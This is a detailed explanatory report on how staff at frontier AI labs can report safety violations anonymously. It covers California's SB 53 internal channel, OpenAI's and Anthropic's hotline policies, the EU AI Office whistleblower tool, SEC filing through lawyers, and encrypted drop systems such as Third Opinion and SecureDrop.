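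The legislature added this restriction late in the process, perhaps deliberately. An earlier version of the bill opened the anonymous process to "an employee", and an amendment changed this to "a covered employee", according to the digests that CalMatters reproduces. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version also described protections for contractors. The final version does not mention contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. A contractor who works full-time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

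The institute thinks most other employees can probably use the channel for some purposes. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblowing law, protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to a colleague with authority to investigate it, and reports made through an internal process necessarily reach such a colleague. So on the institute's reading, a lab's accountant or recruiter who used the channel to report a breach of SB 53 would be legally protected. Only covered employees would be protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. But legal protection does not guarantee access to the channel, and the institute leaves open whether labs will let all employees use it.

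To protect anonymity, a lab should open the channel to all employees, not only those who are covered. The institute warns that companies can probably identify internal reporters, especially if they shrink the pool of possible reporters by keeping other employees out. Suppose that management at the invented lab considers 60 of the 2,000 staff to be covered and restricts the channel to them. Anyone who sees that a report has arrived then knows, without reading it, that one of those 60 people sent it. The reporter has 5.9 bits of anonymity instead of 11.

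The restriction would reduce the engineer's anonymity less, because the report's contents already narrow the author down to eight people. If six of them are covered, the engineer loses a further 0.4 bits of anonymity. The restriction most harms cautious reporters, who keep their first message vague so that they can hide among a large group of possible authors.

Restricting who can report is also hard to enforce without weakening the anonymity of those who are allowed to. If the lab requires a work login, it learns who is reporting. If the form asks about job responsibilities, the answers end up in the report. The lab could give all covered employees the same access code, but someone would eventually pass it on. It is simpler to accept reports from anyone and judge from the contents whether the statute applies. OpenAI already does something close to this. Its policy covers employees, interns,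 agents and what OpenAI calls its extended workforce. OpenAI asks members of the extended workforce to go to their own employer first if the matter involves no OpenAI employees and is not an emergency.

A developer can meet its duty to tell staff about their rights in two ways. It can post a notice in the workplace, give new employees an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff, or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. If the lab sends the yearly notice only to people it considers covered, it ends up with a signed list of everyone entitled to use the channel. Sending the notice to all staff would avoid this problem.

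Anonymity also matters more under SB 53 because the law doesn't protect everyone who uses the channel. An employee needs only good faith to make an anonymous report, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported to have a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. The institute points out that some people will meet the lower standard but not the higher one. They would have no claim under that section if the lab identified and punished them.

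### Monthly updates need a mailbox

Because the lab must send the reporter monthly updates, a one-way form or voicemail box does not satisfy the statute by itself. The lab needs a way to reach the reporter, such as a two-way mailbox or an e-mail account that the reporter has opened under a false name.

OpenAI has an anonymous channel, but its written commitments only partly match the statute. For reports of misconduct, it promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and another message once it has resolved the matter. For AI safety concerns, it promises to follow up and to tell an anonymous reporter when its review has ended, though it says the review is not a formal investigation. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern but counts intentional breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so the engineer's report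 could fall into either category. The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to monthly updates for either one. OpenAI may well send them anyway, but an employee deciding whether to report can't tell from the policy.

Monthly updates also give the reporter a reason to visit the hotline repeatedly, which is dangerous on the lab's own network. If 1% of the 2,000 staff open the hotline's website each month, out of curiosity or for an unrelated complaint, the lab's network log shows about 20 people besides the engineer. If those visits are independent from month to month, the expected number of other people who appear in two consecutive months is 2,000 × 0.01², or 0.2, so the engineer could be the only person in both logs.

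The obvious remedy is for the reporter to check the mailbox from home. A lab can help by posting updates on a fixed schedule, such as the first working day of each month, even when nothing has changed, so that the reporter needs to check only once a month. It could also include any non-urgent questions in these updates. It should not offer e-mail or text reminders unless it explains that the vendor will then hold the reporter's e-mail address or phone number.

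The contents of an update can also expose the reporter. When the engineer reads "We have interviewed the evaluation team," she learns that colleagues are now wondering who reported, which is useful. But if a manager sees that message on her screen, the manager will know who filed the report. Updates should be short, and the mailbox should log the reporter out quickly.

### Officers and directors read the reports

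Sharing reports with the board every quarter addresses one of Saunders's main worries, that a single recipient could suppress an embarrassing report. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the most important feature of the channel, because it also lets the board see how well the channel is working. But it also shows the report to more people who know the staff, and some of them may run the department where the problem arose.

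How much these readers learn depends on whether they see the original report or a summary. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, tells companies that they must share "summaries of disclosures and responses". The statute doesn't mention summaries and refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. A lab that follows the statute literally would circulate the engineer's own sentences, along with whatever they reveal about the engineer's writing style and who was present.

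The "responses" may include more than the lab's replies. The exception for accused officers and directors applies when an employee has alleged wrongdoing "in a disclosure or response", which suggests a response can be something the employee wrote. If so, the board might also receive the engineer's answers to follow-up questions, which are likely to contain details the engineer left out of the first report.

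A careful summary would serve the board nearly as well as the reporter's own words. For example, "A biosecurity test required by the framework did not take place before a launch, and the launch review contains results from an earlier model" would give directors enough to ask questions without revealing how the reporter knows. Lawyers or, eventually, a court will have to decide whether such a summary would satisfy the statute. Until then, a lab should warn reporters on the form itself that officers and directors may read their exact words.

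The exception for accused people covers only officers and directors, and the manager who copied the old results is probably neither. Section 1107.1 does not stop an officer who receives the report from forwarding it to that manager and asking for an explanation. The exception also depends on what the reporter knows. If a senior officer approved the false entry without the engineer's knowledge, the engineer will not accuse that officer, who will then receive the report.

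Leaving someone out can reveal that a report exists. A director who receives cases 11 and 13 may ask what happened to case 12. Numbering each recipient's cases separately would hide the gap, but colleagues could still mention the missing case at a board meeting. The quarterly schedule can also help readers guess who sent a report. If a package contains only one, they know it was sent in the past three months and can think back to who was unhappy at the time.

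### Possible changes to the law

FindLaw's copy of section 1107.1 gives the text as of 1 January 2026. California's governor signs many bills in September and October, and most of them take effect the following January, so an employee relying on the section in 2027 should check the text again.

Federal law has not displaced California's requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the year to November 2026: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute. The executive order, signed in December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*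 (Keith, 2026) still described the states as legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the bill that comes closest to changing this. Its original text would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It does not list internal reporting channels. But the anonymous channel depends partly on the rest of SB 53, because one of the two things staff can report through it is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. If a federal law overrode the duty to follow a published framework, the lab would still have to maintain the channel, but the skipped evaluation might no longer break state law. The engineer would then have to argue that skipping it created a catastrophic risk, which would reveal more about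 their expertise.

This now looks less likely under that bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns the clause into a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of that month. A draft bill that Anthropic had privately circulated would have gone further. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. If enacted, it would create the same problem for SB 53's channel.

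### What the AI companies promise

OpenAI has published the most detail. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the January 2026 version of the company's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The policy does not name the hotline's vendor, but the web address suggests it is Integrity Line, a product of the German compliance-software company EQS Group.

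OpenAI promises people in the European Union that it will not reveal a reporter's identity or "information from which their identity may be directly or indirectly deduced". This would cover the engineer's remark about the meeting as well as their name. OpenAI assures staff elsewhere more generally that it shares information with a limited number of people who need to know. In South Korea, the company reserves the right to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment, but not of someone who reports a safety concern.

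The policy explicitly mentions former staff only in its European part. The general definition covers employees, agents, interns, the extended workforce and others who provide services to the company. Since the hotline is on the open web, someone who left last month could presumably still send a report, but the policy gives no clear assurance that OpenAI would treat it like one from a current employee. If former employees can report, this also helps protect current staff, because the anonymity set (the people who could have written a report) is larger and a manager cannot assume that the author still works at the company.

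Anthropic's anonymous channel has a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A policy Anthropic published in December 2025 describes the channel in more detail. AIWI reports that the channel runs on software from NAVEX, a large hotline vendor, and that research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it. The reporting page works without a company login, so current staff can use a personal device and former staff can also reach it.

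Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the framework. Someone in that role can understand a report about a skipped evaluation without asking many colleagues for help, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team consults subject-matter experts, some of whom might work alongside the person who filed the report. But someone who knows the evaluation teams well can also more easily guess who wrote it.

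A dedicated channel can also make it easier to identify who reported a safety violation. If a security team notices that an employee visited a hotline page that takes every kind of complaint, the visit could be about expenses or harassment, whereas a visit to a page used only for breaches of the safety framework strongly suggests a safety report. Anthropic could reduce this risk by taking all its anonymous reports through a single page and sorting them afterwards.

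Less is public about the other companies. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, scored AI companies' whistleblowing systems out of 10 on several criteria. The table shows its scores for anonymous two-way reporting and for having a channel run by an outside provider. The last column shows how the companies described their policies in the institute's survey.

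| Company | Anonymous two-way reporting | Channel run by outside provider | Company's survey answer on anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 10 | Technical protections, plus confidentiality for people who give a name |
| Anthropic | 10 | 0 | Technical protections, plus confidentiality for people who give a name |
| Google | 10 | 0 | Technical protections (answer from Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 10 | 10 | No answer |
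| xAI | 5 | 0 | Anonymous reports allowed, no technical measures specified |

The three Chinese companies in the assessment, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored zero on both criteria. The institute did not assess Microsoft.

These scores indicate which features a company claims to have. The institute drew on published documents and the companies' survey answers, so a company can score 10 without anyone having checked its vendor's logs or tried to trace a test report. Anthropic's zero for an outside provider is out of date. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy, and the document that mentions NAVEX came out the following month.

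Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that Google's code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. xAI said it had a policy but did not publish it. Outsiders, including prospective employees, cannot tell from these answers how either company handles a reporter's metadata. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to offer an anonymous channel because they are listed in the United States, but only for complaints about accounting and auditing. A company can comply without deciding who should read a report about a missing biosecurity test.

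A promise not to try to identify the engineer would help them most. OpenAI comes closest by promising to respect requests for anonymity from people who raise safety concerns through the Integrity Line. That promise does not forbid a manager to compare the report with old e-mails, or a security analyst to check who opened the launch review on the day the report arrived. A lab could prohibit both in one sentence of its policy and treat a breach as retaliation. It would need an exception for investigators who must examine the access log for another reason, such as finding out who made the false entry, and it would have to keep their findings from the evaluation team's managers.

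## Reporting anonymously to a regulator: the EU AI Office's tool

An employee who doubts the lab's promises can report to a regulator, so the lab does not read the report first. On 24 November 2025 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models, announced the AI Act Whistleblower Tool. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first channel of its kind in the world, though AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not fully independent. The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against model developers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

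### Who may report, and what

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose AI model, or an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that these systems include those a developer builds on its own model, so a lab's chatbot would normally count. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's list of eligible people, which includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of management bodies. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers, and notes that people outside the EU can also use the tool. This group is much larger than the "covered employees" of California's SB 53, and the lab has no say in who belongs to it.

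People can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, and also other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. They may write in any official EU language and attach documents.

The Commission runs two other reporting channels, and both require a name. Anyone can use the complaints tool, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers. The *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* accepts those complaints, but only from companies that build on another company's model. The engineer's report about the skipped evaluation falls under Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk". The whistleblower tool is therefore the only one of the three channels open to the engineer, even if they are willing to give a name.

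### The inbox and its deadlines

The tool works much like a hotline vendor's mailbox. The reporter returns to a secure inbox to read updates and answer follow-up questions, and the European Commission says they can do both while remaining anonymous. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives the timetable:

- within seven working days, the AI Office confirms that it has received the report;
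- within 14 working days, it tells the reporter whether it is competent to handle the case;
- within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it gives feedback on what it has done.

A reporter who wants only these messages could visit the inbox three times in three months, which leaves fewer traces than checking California's monthly updates would over a longer investigation. But the AI Office may post a question at any time. If the engineer opens the inbox in the third week and then stays away until the three-month deadline, the AI Office could wait more than two months to learn which launch review to request. It could avoid this by announcing in its first message the dates when it will post questions.

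AIWI reports that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. They don't know the engineer's colleagues and can't search the lab's calendars or access logs, so they would find it much harder than the manager to guess who wrote the report. Like a hotline operator, they would also find it harder to tell which details could identify the reporter, so a reporter who mentions the meeting should ask the AI Office not to repeat it.

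The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool, how many of them stayed anonymous or how many reports led to an inquiry. EU countries must send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their national authorities, if those statistics are available centrally, but the AI Office does not have this duty. A yearly total would help people considering a report judge whether the tool works. A breakdown by company would be riskier, because a lab listed with one report would know to look for the source.

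### What "certified encryption" covers

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the Commission said at the launch that "certified encryption mechanisms" guaranteed the highest level of confidentiality and data protection. AIWI describes the platform as ISO-certified but does not name the standard. ISO certificates for this sort of service usually concern how a company manages information security. Such a certificate would offer some assurance, because an auditor would have examined the operator's procedures, but it would not show that the operator cannot read the reports.

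Encryption between the reporter's browser and the server stops the owner of an office network from reading the report in transit. Encrypting the stored files protects them if someone steals a copy. The platform's operator can read a report only if it holds the decryption keys, and the Commission's public description of the tool does not cover who holds them. A court that ordered the operator to hand over a report would get readable text if the operator has the keys, but unreadable data if only the AI Office has them.

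The tool runs on Integrity Line, the platform that OpenAI's hotline also seems to use. If it does, one company relays both the reports OpenAI's staff make internally and the reports they make about OpenAI to the AI Office. This doesn't mean that OpenAI can see the reports to the AI Office. But if the platform kept network addresses, someone who used both channels from home could leave the same address in both sets of records, and a court would need only that company's help to compare them.

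The tool's web address also contains the words "AI Act whistleblower", so a lab's security team that saw it in the network logs could easily tell why an employee had visited. The Commission could switch to a neutral address at almost no cost.

The reporter cannot check the tool's other protections and has to trust the AI Office and its vendor that the servers keep no network addresses, that only the three staff members open reports, and that those staff follow the confidentiality policy. AIWI thinks the policy reads well but acknowledges that it "cannot verify these protections in practice".

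### What changed on 2 August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but little legal protection. The Commission warned users that the law did not yet protect them from retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. Some reports were already protected because they fell under EU rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI argued that the AI Act was also a product-safety law, but an employee relying on that argument would have had to convince a court.

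The main protection comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of AI Act breaches. This took effect on 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether the Directive protects someone who reported before that date and whose employer identified them afterwards.

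Article 6(2) of the Directive lets each country decide whether its authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports. Article 9 requires companies to follow up anonymous reports diligently where national law provides for it. Article 6(3) protects people who report anonymously but are later identified and suffer retaliation, on the same conditions as anyone else. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true and within the Directive's scope, and they must have used a permitted channel. Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies, such as the AI Office, on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities, and it doesn't distinguish between named and anonymous reports.

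Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, expected people who report to national authorities to be better protected than those who report directly to the EU. They wrote before the tool existed, and Article 6(4) suggests that the difference is now small. They acknowledge that some national authorities do not take anonymous reports, and warn that countries may be slow to update the national laws that put the Directive into effect.

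If the lab works out that the engineer sent the report and dismisses them, Article 21(5) requires the engineer to establish that they made a report and suffered a detriment. A court then presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, and the lab has to prove that it had justified grounds. The wording doesn't require the engineer to prove that the lab knew who had reported, which would usually be the hardest thing to prove for someone who had tried to stay anonymous.

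To claim the protection, the engineer has to prove that the report was theirs, which means giving up whatever anonymity they have left. The simplest way to prove it would be to open the inbox in front of the court, so an anonymous reporter has a reason to keep the login details for years, despite the risk that someone finds them.

A colleague whom the lab wrongly suspects and dismisses could have a weaker claim than the person who made the report. The Directive covers "third persons who are connected with the reporting persons" and who could suffer retaliation, including colleagues. But the presumption in Article 21(5) applies to someone who made a report, and the colleague didn't make one.

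Article 16 forbids the recipient of a report to disclose the reporter's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, without the reporter's explicit consent. An exception applies when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case, including to protect the rights of the accused, and the requirement is necessary and proportionate. The authority must normally warn the reporter first. If the AI Office never had the reporter's name, it can't disclose it, but it might have to disclose what the reporter wrote. Article 16 binds national governments rather than the AI Office, but AIWI says the Office has voluntarily adopted the same confidentiality standard.

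This retaliation protection doesn't cover most staff at American labs. Koivula and Koch explain that it applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco on a Californian contract can use the tool, but if the lab identifies them, they have to rely on American law.

### Asking for the documents without revealing the report

The AI Office can obtain the evidence that the engineer would rather not copy. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

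An investigator would naturally ask for the raw results and computer logs of the biological-weapons test on the new model. If the test never took place, the lab would have nothing to send. But even if the request didn't quote the report, the manager who made the false entry would immediately see that somebody had reported it, probably one of the eight people who knew.

The AI Office could instead ask for the results of all severe-risk evaluations of the lab's last two models, along with the records used to approve their release. Because of the engineer's report, the Office would know to check the reply for identical biosecurity figures for both models. The request looks like routine supervision to a lab that doesn't know about the report, and any of the 2,000 staff, or none of them, might have prompted it. If the lab presents the copied figures as genuine, it also risks a fine for supplying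 misleading information.

Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to reveal what prompted a request. "To assess compliance with Article 55" would probably be an adequate purpose. Article 92, which lets the Commission request access to a model so that it or independent experts can evaluate it, is stricter because the request must state its reasons as well as its purpose. With access, experts could find out how much the model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, but not whether the lab had tested this before the launch.

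The AI Office can now include a precise question prompted by a report in its routine requests for information, where it is less noticeable. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to general-purpose model providers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. If the engineer had reported in early August, the Office could have added a question about release records to every provider's list. A separate letter to one lab in October would attract more attention.

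The law also lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. This may save time when a company has misunderstood its duties. In the engineer's case, it would give the manager a chance to correct the launch review and look for the source before the lab had to produce anything.

### Filing through a lawyer

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, relies on lawyers rather than a website to keep the reporter's name separate from the report. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous and remain eligible for a reward has to hire a lawyer, who checks the client's identity, keeps the signed form and files the report without the client's name. The SEC then sends its questions to the lawyer.

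This arrangement gives the SEC a source whose identity a lawyer has checked. The lawyer can look at a passport and an employment contract, and would risk their professional reputation by lying. The AI Office has to judge from the text alone whether an anonymous reporter works at the lab. The lawyer can also remove any mention of the meeting from the engineer's draft, and the engineer never has to visit a whistleblowing website.

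The AI Office offers no reward, whereas the SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Few people receive an SEC award. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, though awards often relate to tips from earlier years.

The reporter has to trust a lawyer with their name. Legal privilege protects their conversations with the lawyer better than a hotline vendor's contract would, but it has exceptions, and a law firm can have a break-in or send an email to the wrong address. Lawyers who work on these cases often take a share of the award. A whistleblower who wants the award also has to reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays.

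The SEC enforces securities law, not AI safety commitments. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, argues that its whistleblower programme may cover even a privately owned lab if the lab has filed a Form D, the notice of a private sale of securities. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in finding clients. Even if the programme applies, the engineer would still have to link the skipped evaluation to a breach of securities law, for instance by showing that the lab told investors it had completed its safety tests. Very few people would know both what the lab told investors and what the evaluation team did.

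The engineer can also get legal advice without reporting to the SEC. AIWI lists organisations that offer AI staff free legal counsel, in some cases with an anonymous first consultation. A lawyer could review a draft before the engineer submits it through the EU tool, possibly without knowing the engineer's name.

### What 30 past cases show about anonymity

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through both lawyers and an online platform. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews,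 news articles and academic sources.

Four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. The source of the Panama Papers, a leak of records on offshore companies, never revealed their identity, even to the journalists who received the files. Reporters at the *New York Times* protected the fourth, Thomas Tamm. His name became public, but Beri and Baker don't count this as a breach because he had told the reporters they did not have to go to jail for him.

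Four cases are too few to show that anonymity fails half the time. Even if they were a random sample of anonymous whistleblowers, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The sample is also biased, because Beri and Baker chose from lists of famous people, and journalists can more easily make someone famous when they know the person's identity. The researchers attribute much of the low figure of 13% to this bias. They also suspect that distress led some whistleblowers to overlook the option of anonymity.

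Their data on the order in which people report may be more useful to the engineer. Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last one outside it. Reporting internally before going outside is reasonable, but it damages anonymity. If the engineer has already objected to the manager in person, the manager will think of that conversation as soon as the AI Office's letter arrives, even if the tool hasn't revealed the engineer's identity. At least 57% of the sample suffered retaliation.

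The four who sought anonymity took their information to journalists or, in Manning's case, to WikiLeaks, so the sample contains no anonymous report to a regulator. Beri and Baker's case for such a channel depends on the plausible argument that an employer can't punish someone it can't identify. Better evidence would be hard to find in public lists because people who report to a regulator and stay anonymous are unlikely to appear on them.

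## Encrypted drop systems: Third Opinion and CoverDrop

Someone who reports through a company hotline or the AI Office's tool has to trust the operator not to keep their network address. An encrypted drop system makes most of that trust unnecessary. It receives encrypted messages or files, usually over Tor, so the operator never gets the sender's address. Newsrooms have used such systems for years, and at least one organisation now runs one for people at frontier AI labs.

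### One question through Third Opinion

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), formerly OAISIS, runs Third Opinion, a free service for lab staff who have seen something worrying but aren't sure how serious it is. Staff submit questions instead of reports. AIWI finds independent experts to answer them and promises not to act on a question without the asker's consent. The engineer from the invented case might well need this service, because they know that nobody ran the biological-weapons test on the new model but may not know whether experts would consider it reckless to reuse the old results or defensible because the two models barely differ.

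AIWI's *Third Opinion* page tells people to use a private computer, since a work machine could record what they type. It also suggests connecting through a café network they don't regularly use and running Tails, an operating system designed to leave no trace on the computer. People open the question form in Tor Browser because it isn't on the ordinary web.

The form runs on GlobaLeaks, free software for receiving anonymous submissions. AIWI hosts its own copy on dedicated servers in Germany. When the engineer submits a question, the software generates a 16-digit return code, which is the only way to get back into the conversation. GlobaLeaks' *Application security* explains that the code is formatted like a phone number to make it easier to hide. As with a hotline's mailbox, the engineer has to keep checking for replies, every day or two at first and every three to five days while the experts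 are answering.

AIWI's staff read submissions on computers that run Qubes OS, which divides one machine into compartments that behave like separate computers. Malicious software in a submission should stay in the compartment where staff opened the submission. Compartments for untrusted material either have no network connection or connect only through Tor.

Next, the staff help improve the question. In AIWI's example, an employee named Tom asks "Should my lab publish their model evals?" and ends up with more useful questions about under what circumstances labs should publish their evaluations and what leading labs have done so far. They work this out over anonymous calling software, with the camera off and no real names. The call still reveals Tom's voice, and people who spend their careers talking to AI lab staff may recognise it. The engineer would do better to ask whether the whole exchange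 can stay in writing.

AIWI recruits experts for each question and has no standing panel. The asker can suggest experts and can insist that only people whose names they know see the question. To choose experts with no ties to the asker's employer, AIWI needs to know what type of organisation it is, but not its name. The experts agree to confidentiality before they see the question, although they may let it inform their research. In Tom's case, the answers take about three weeks. AIWI relays the answers and any follow-up questions, and can then introduce the asker to a support organisation whose conversations with them are legally privileged.

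However, if the engineer suggests a biosecurity researcher they used to work with, that researcher may guess who is asking. Describing the expertise needed instead of naming an expert would be safer.

AIWI deletes a conversation after 21 days of inactivity, compared with GlobaLeaks' default of 90 days. The software also overwrites deleted records so they are hard to recover, which protects the engineer if someone seizes the server later. But an engineer who checks only once a month to reduce their exposure might find the conversation gone.

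### How Tor protects the sender

Tor Browser picks a chain of three relays from the thousands that volunteers run, and wraps the engineer's message in a layer of encryption for each. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the message next. The first relay therefore has the engineer's network address but not the message's final destination.

Third Opinion is an "onion service", a server that people can reach only inside Tor. The last relay in the engineer's chain would contact an ordinary website directly, but an onion service builds its own chain of relays, and the two chains meet in the middle. The server therefore never receives the engineer's address, and the engineer never learns where the server is.

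GlobaLeaks' developers also designed the software not to log identifying metadata. Even if it did, or if someone broke into the server, Tor would keep the engineer's address hidden unless the intruder also found a flaw in Tor Browser. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* classes people who use Tor Browser carefully as anonymous and people who use an ordinary browser as only "confidential", because third parties might log their addresses. Some GlobaLeaks sites accept both kinds of browser, but Third Opinion accepts only Tor, so nobody can choose the weaker option by mistake.

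Tor is weaker against someone who can watch both ends of the connection. If a burst of data leaves the engineer's home and a burst of the same size reaches the server moments later, an observer who sees both can link them. An intelligence agency might be able to watch both ends, but an AI lab probably couldn't.

### Why Third Opinion doesn't want secrets

AIWI asks people to leave out confidential information and anything that could identify them or their employer. It suggests they consider whether a knowledgeable teammate could tell who wrote the question. This is a good test because that teammate is the observer who knows the most.

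The question "Is it acceptable to copy the previous model's biosecurity results into a launch review?" fails the test because the manager who copied them would recognise the incident immediately. The engineer could ask "When can a lab rely on an earlier model's results instead of repeating a dangerous-capability test?", which could come from anyone at any lab. An expert can still give a useful answer, for example that the new model must score no higher than the old one on related tests, and the engineer can check privately whether that was true. But if the question arrives in the week after a prominent launch, the expert may guess which lab it is about.

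If the question contains no secrets, a court also has less to find. Third Opinion is not a law firm, so the engineer can't count on legal privilege. A court could order AIWI to hand over any conversation it had not yet deleted, and could require AIWI's staff to testify about what they remember, including the sound of the engineer's voice. It could also approach the experts, whose own notes AIWI cannot delete. AIWI encrypts its disks, but a judge could order anyone who has a login to use it. The court could not get the engineer's network address from AIWI, which never had it.

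Leaving out confidential information also protects the engineer from their employer. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A company would have much less reason to object to a general question about testing standards, even if it found out who had asked.

The drawback is that a general question tends to get a general answer. AIWI therefore tells people to be as specific as they can without identifying themselves, but someone on a team of eight may not be able to give much detail. Even if the answer is good, nobody has yet told a regulator about the skipped test.

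AIWI still offered Third Opinion in July 2026 but does not appear to have published how many people have used it or what they did with the answers. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* counts 30 selected anonymous disclosures about AI companies that AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. The count does not measure how many of those people, if any, had used Third Opinion. Outsiders can therefore assess the service's design but cannot tell whether lab staff trust it.

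### What open code and audits can show

GlobaLeaks' source code is public, so the engineer, or more realistically a programmer they trust, can confirm that the published version generates a random return code and doesn't log visitors' addresses. OpenAI's staff can't check the Integrity Line's code this way.

For people who can't read code, outside audits are the best alternative. Radically Open Security (2019), a security-testing firm, reported that encryption in GlobaLeaks was still experimental, and that the server generated users' private keys and stored them in encrypted form. Grönke and Bointon (2022), in *Penetration Test Report*, examined the code again, along with the security practices of whistleblowers and server administrators. GlobaLeaks now describes encryption of answers and attachments as a normal part of the software.

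AIWI calls its tool "end-to-end encrypted", which usually means that only the two people in a conversation can read it, but GlobaLeaks uses the phrase for the connection between the reporter's browser and its platform. GlobaLeaks says its server creates the return code and briefly decrypts a user's keys to handle each request. Someone who secretly controlled the running server could therefore probably read a conversation while it was in progress, though they still wouldn't see the engineer's address.

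The software also has an optional feature that helps organisations recover lost accounts. GlobaLeaks' *Encryption Protocol*, from an older version of the documentation, warns that people who hold the feature's "escrow keys" might be able to open other users' accounts. The public code doesn't show whether AIWI has turned this feature on or whether any operator runs an unmodified copy, and an audit covers only one version of the software at one time.

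SecureDrop, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation develops for newsrooms, relies less on the server. It also receives files over Tor, and according to 7ASecurity, another security-testing firm, SecureDrop records only the date and time of each transfer. In the traditional setup, the server encrypts each submission so that only a computer that never goes online can decrypt it. Journalists download the encrypted file, carry it to that computer on a USB stick and read it there in Tails. Someone who later breaks into the server can't read old submissions because the key isn't stored there. GlobaLeaks recommends similar precautions for dangerous cases but also lets recipients read reports in a browser, which is faster.

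Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop completes sixth security audit* reports one medium-severity and two low-severity vulnerabilities, all of which the developers fixed. The auditor, 7ASecurity (2024), also warned of malicious journalists and compromised journalist accounts. Better code cannot rule out this risk, which also applies to AIWI's staff.

### Using Tor can itself attract attention

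Tor hides which site the engineer visited, but whoever runs the network they use can normally tell that they used Tor, because the addresses of most relays are public. GlobaLeaks recommends add-ons that disguise the traffic, which help but must also be set up correctly. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* notes that the number of daily Tor users varies greatly between countries, and it must vary greatly between offices too.

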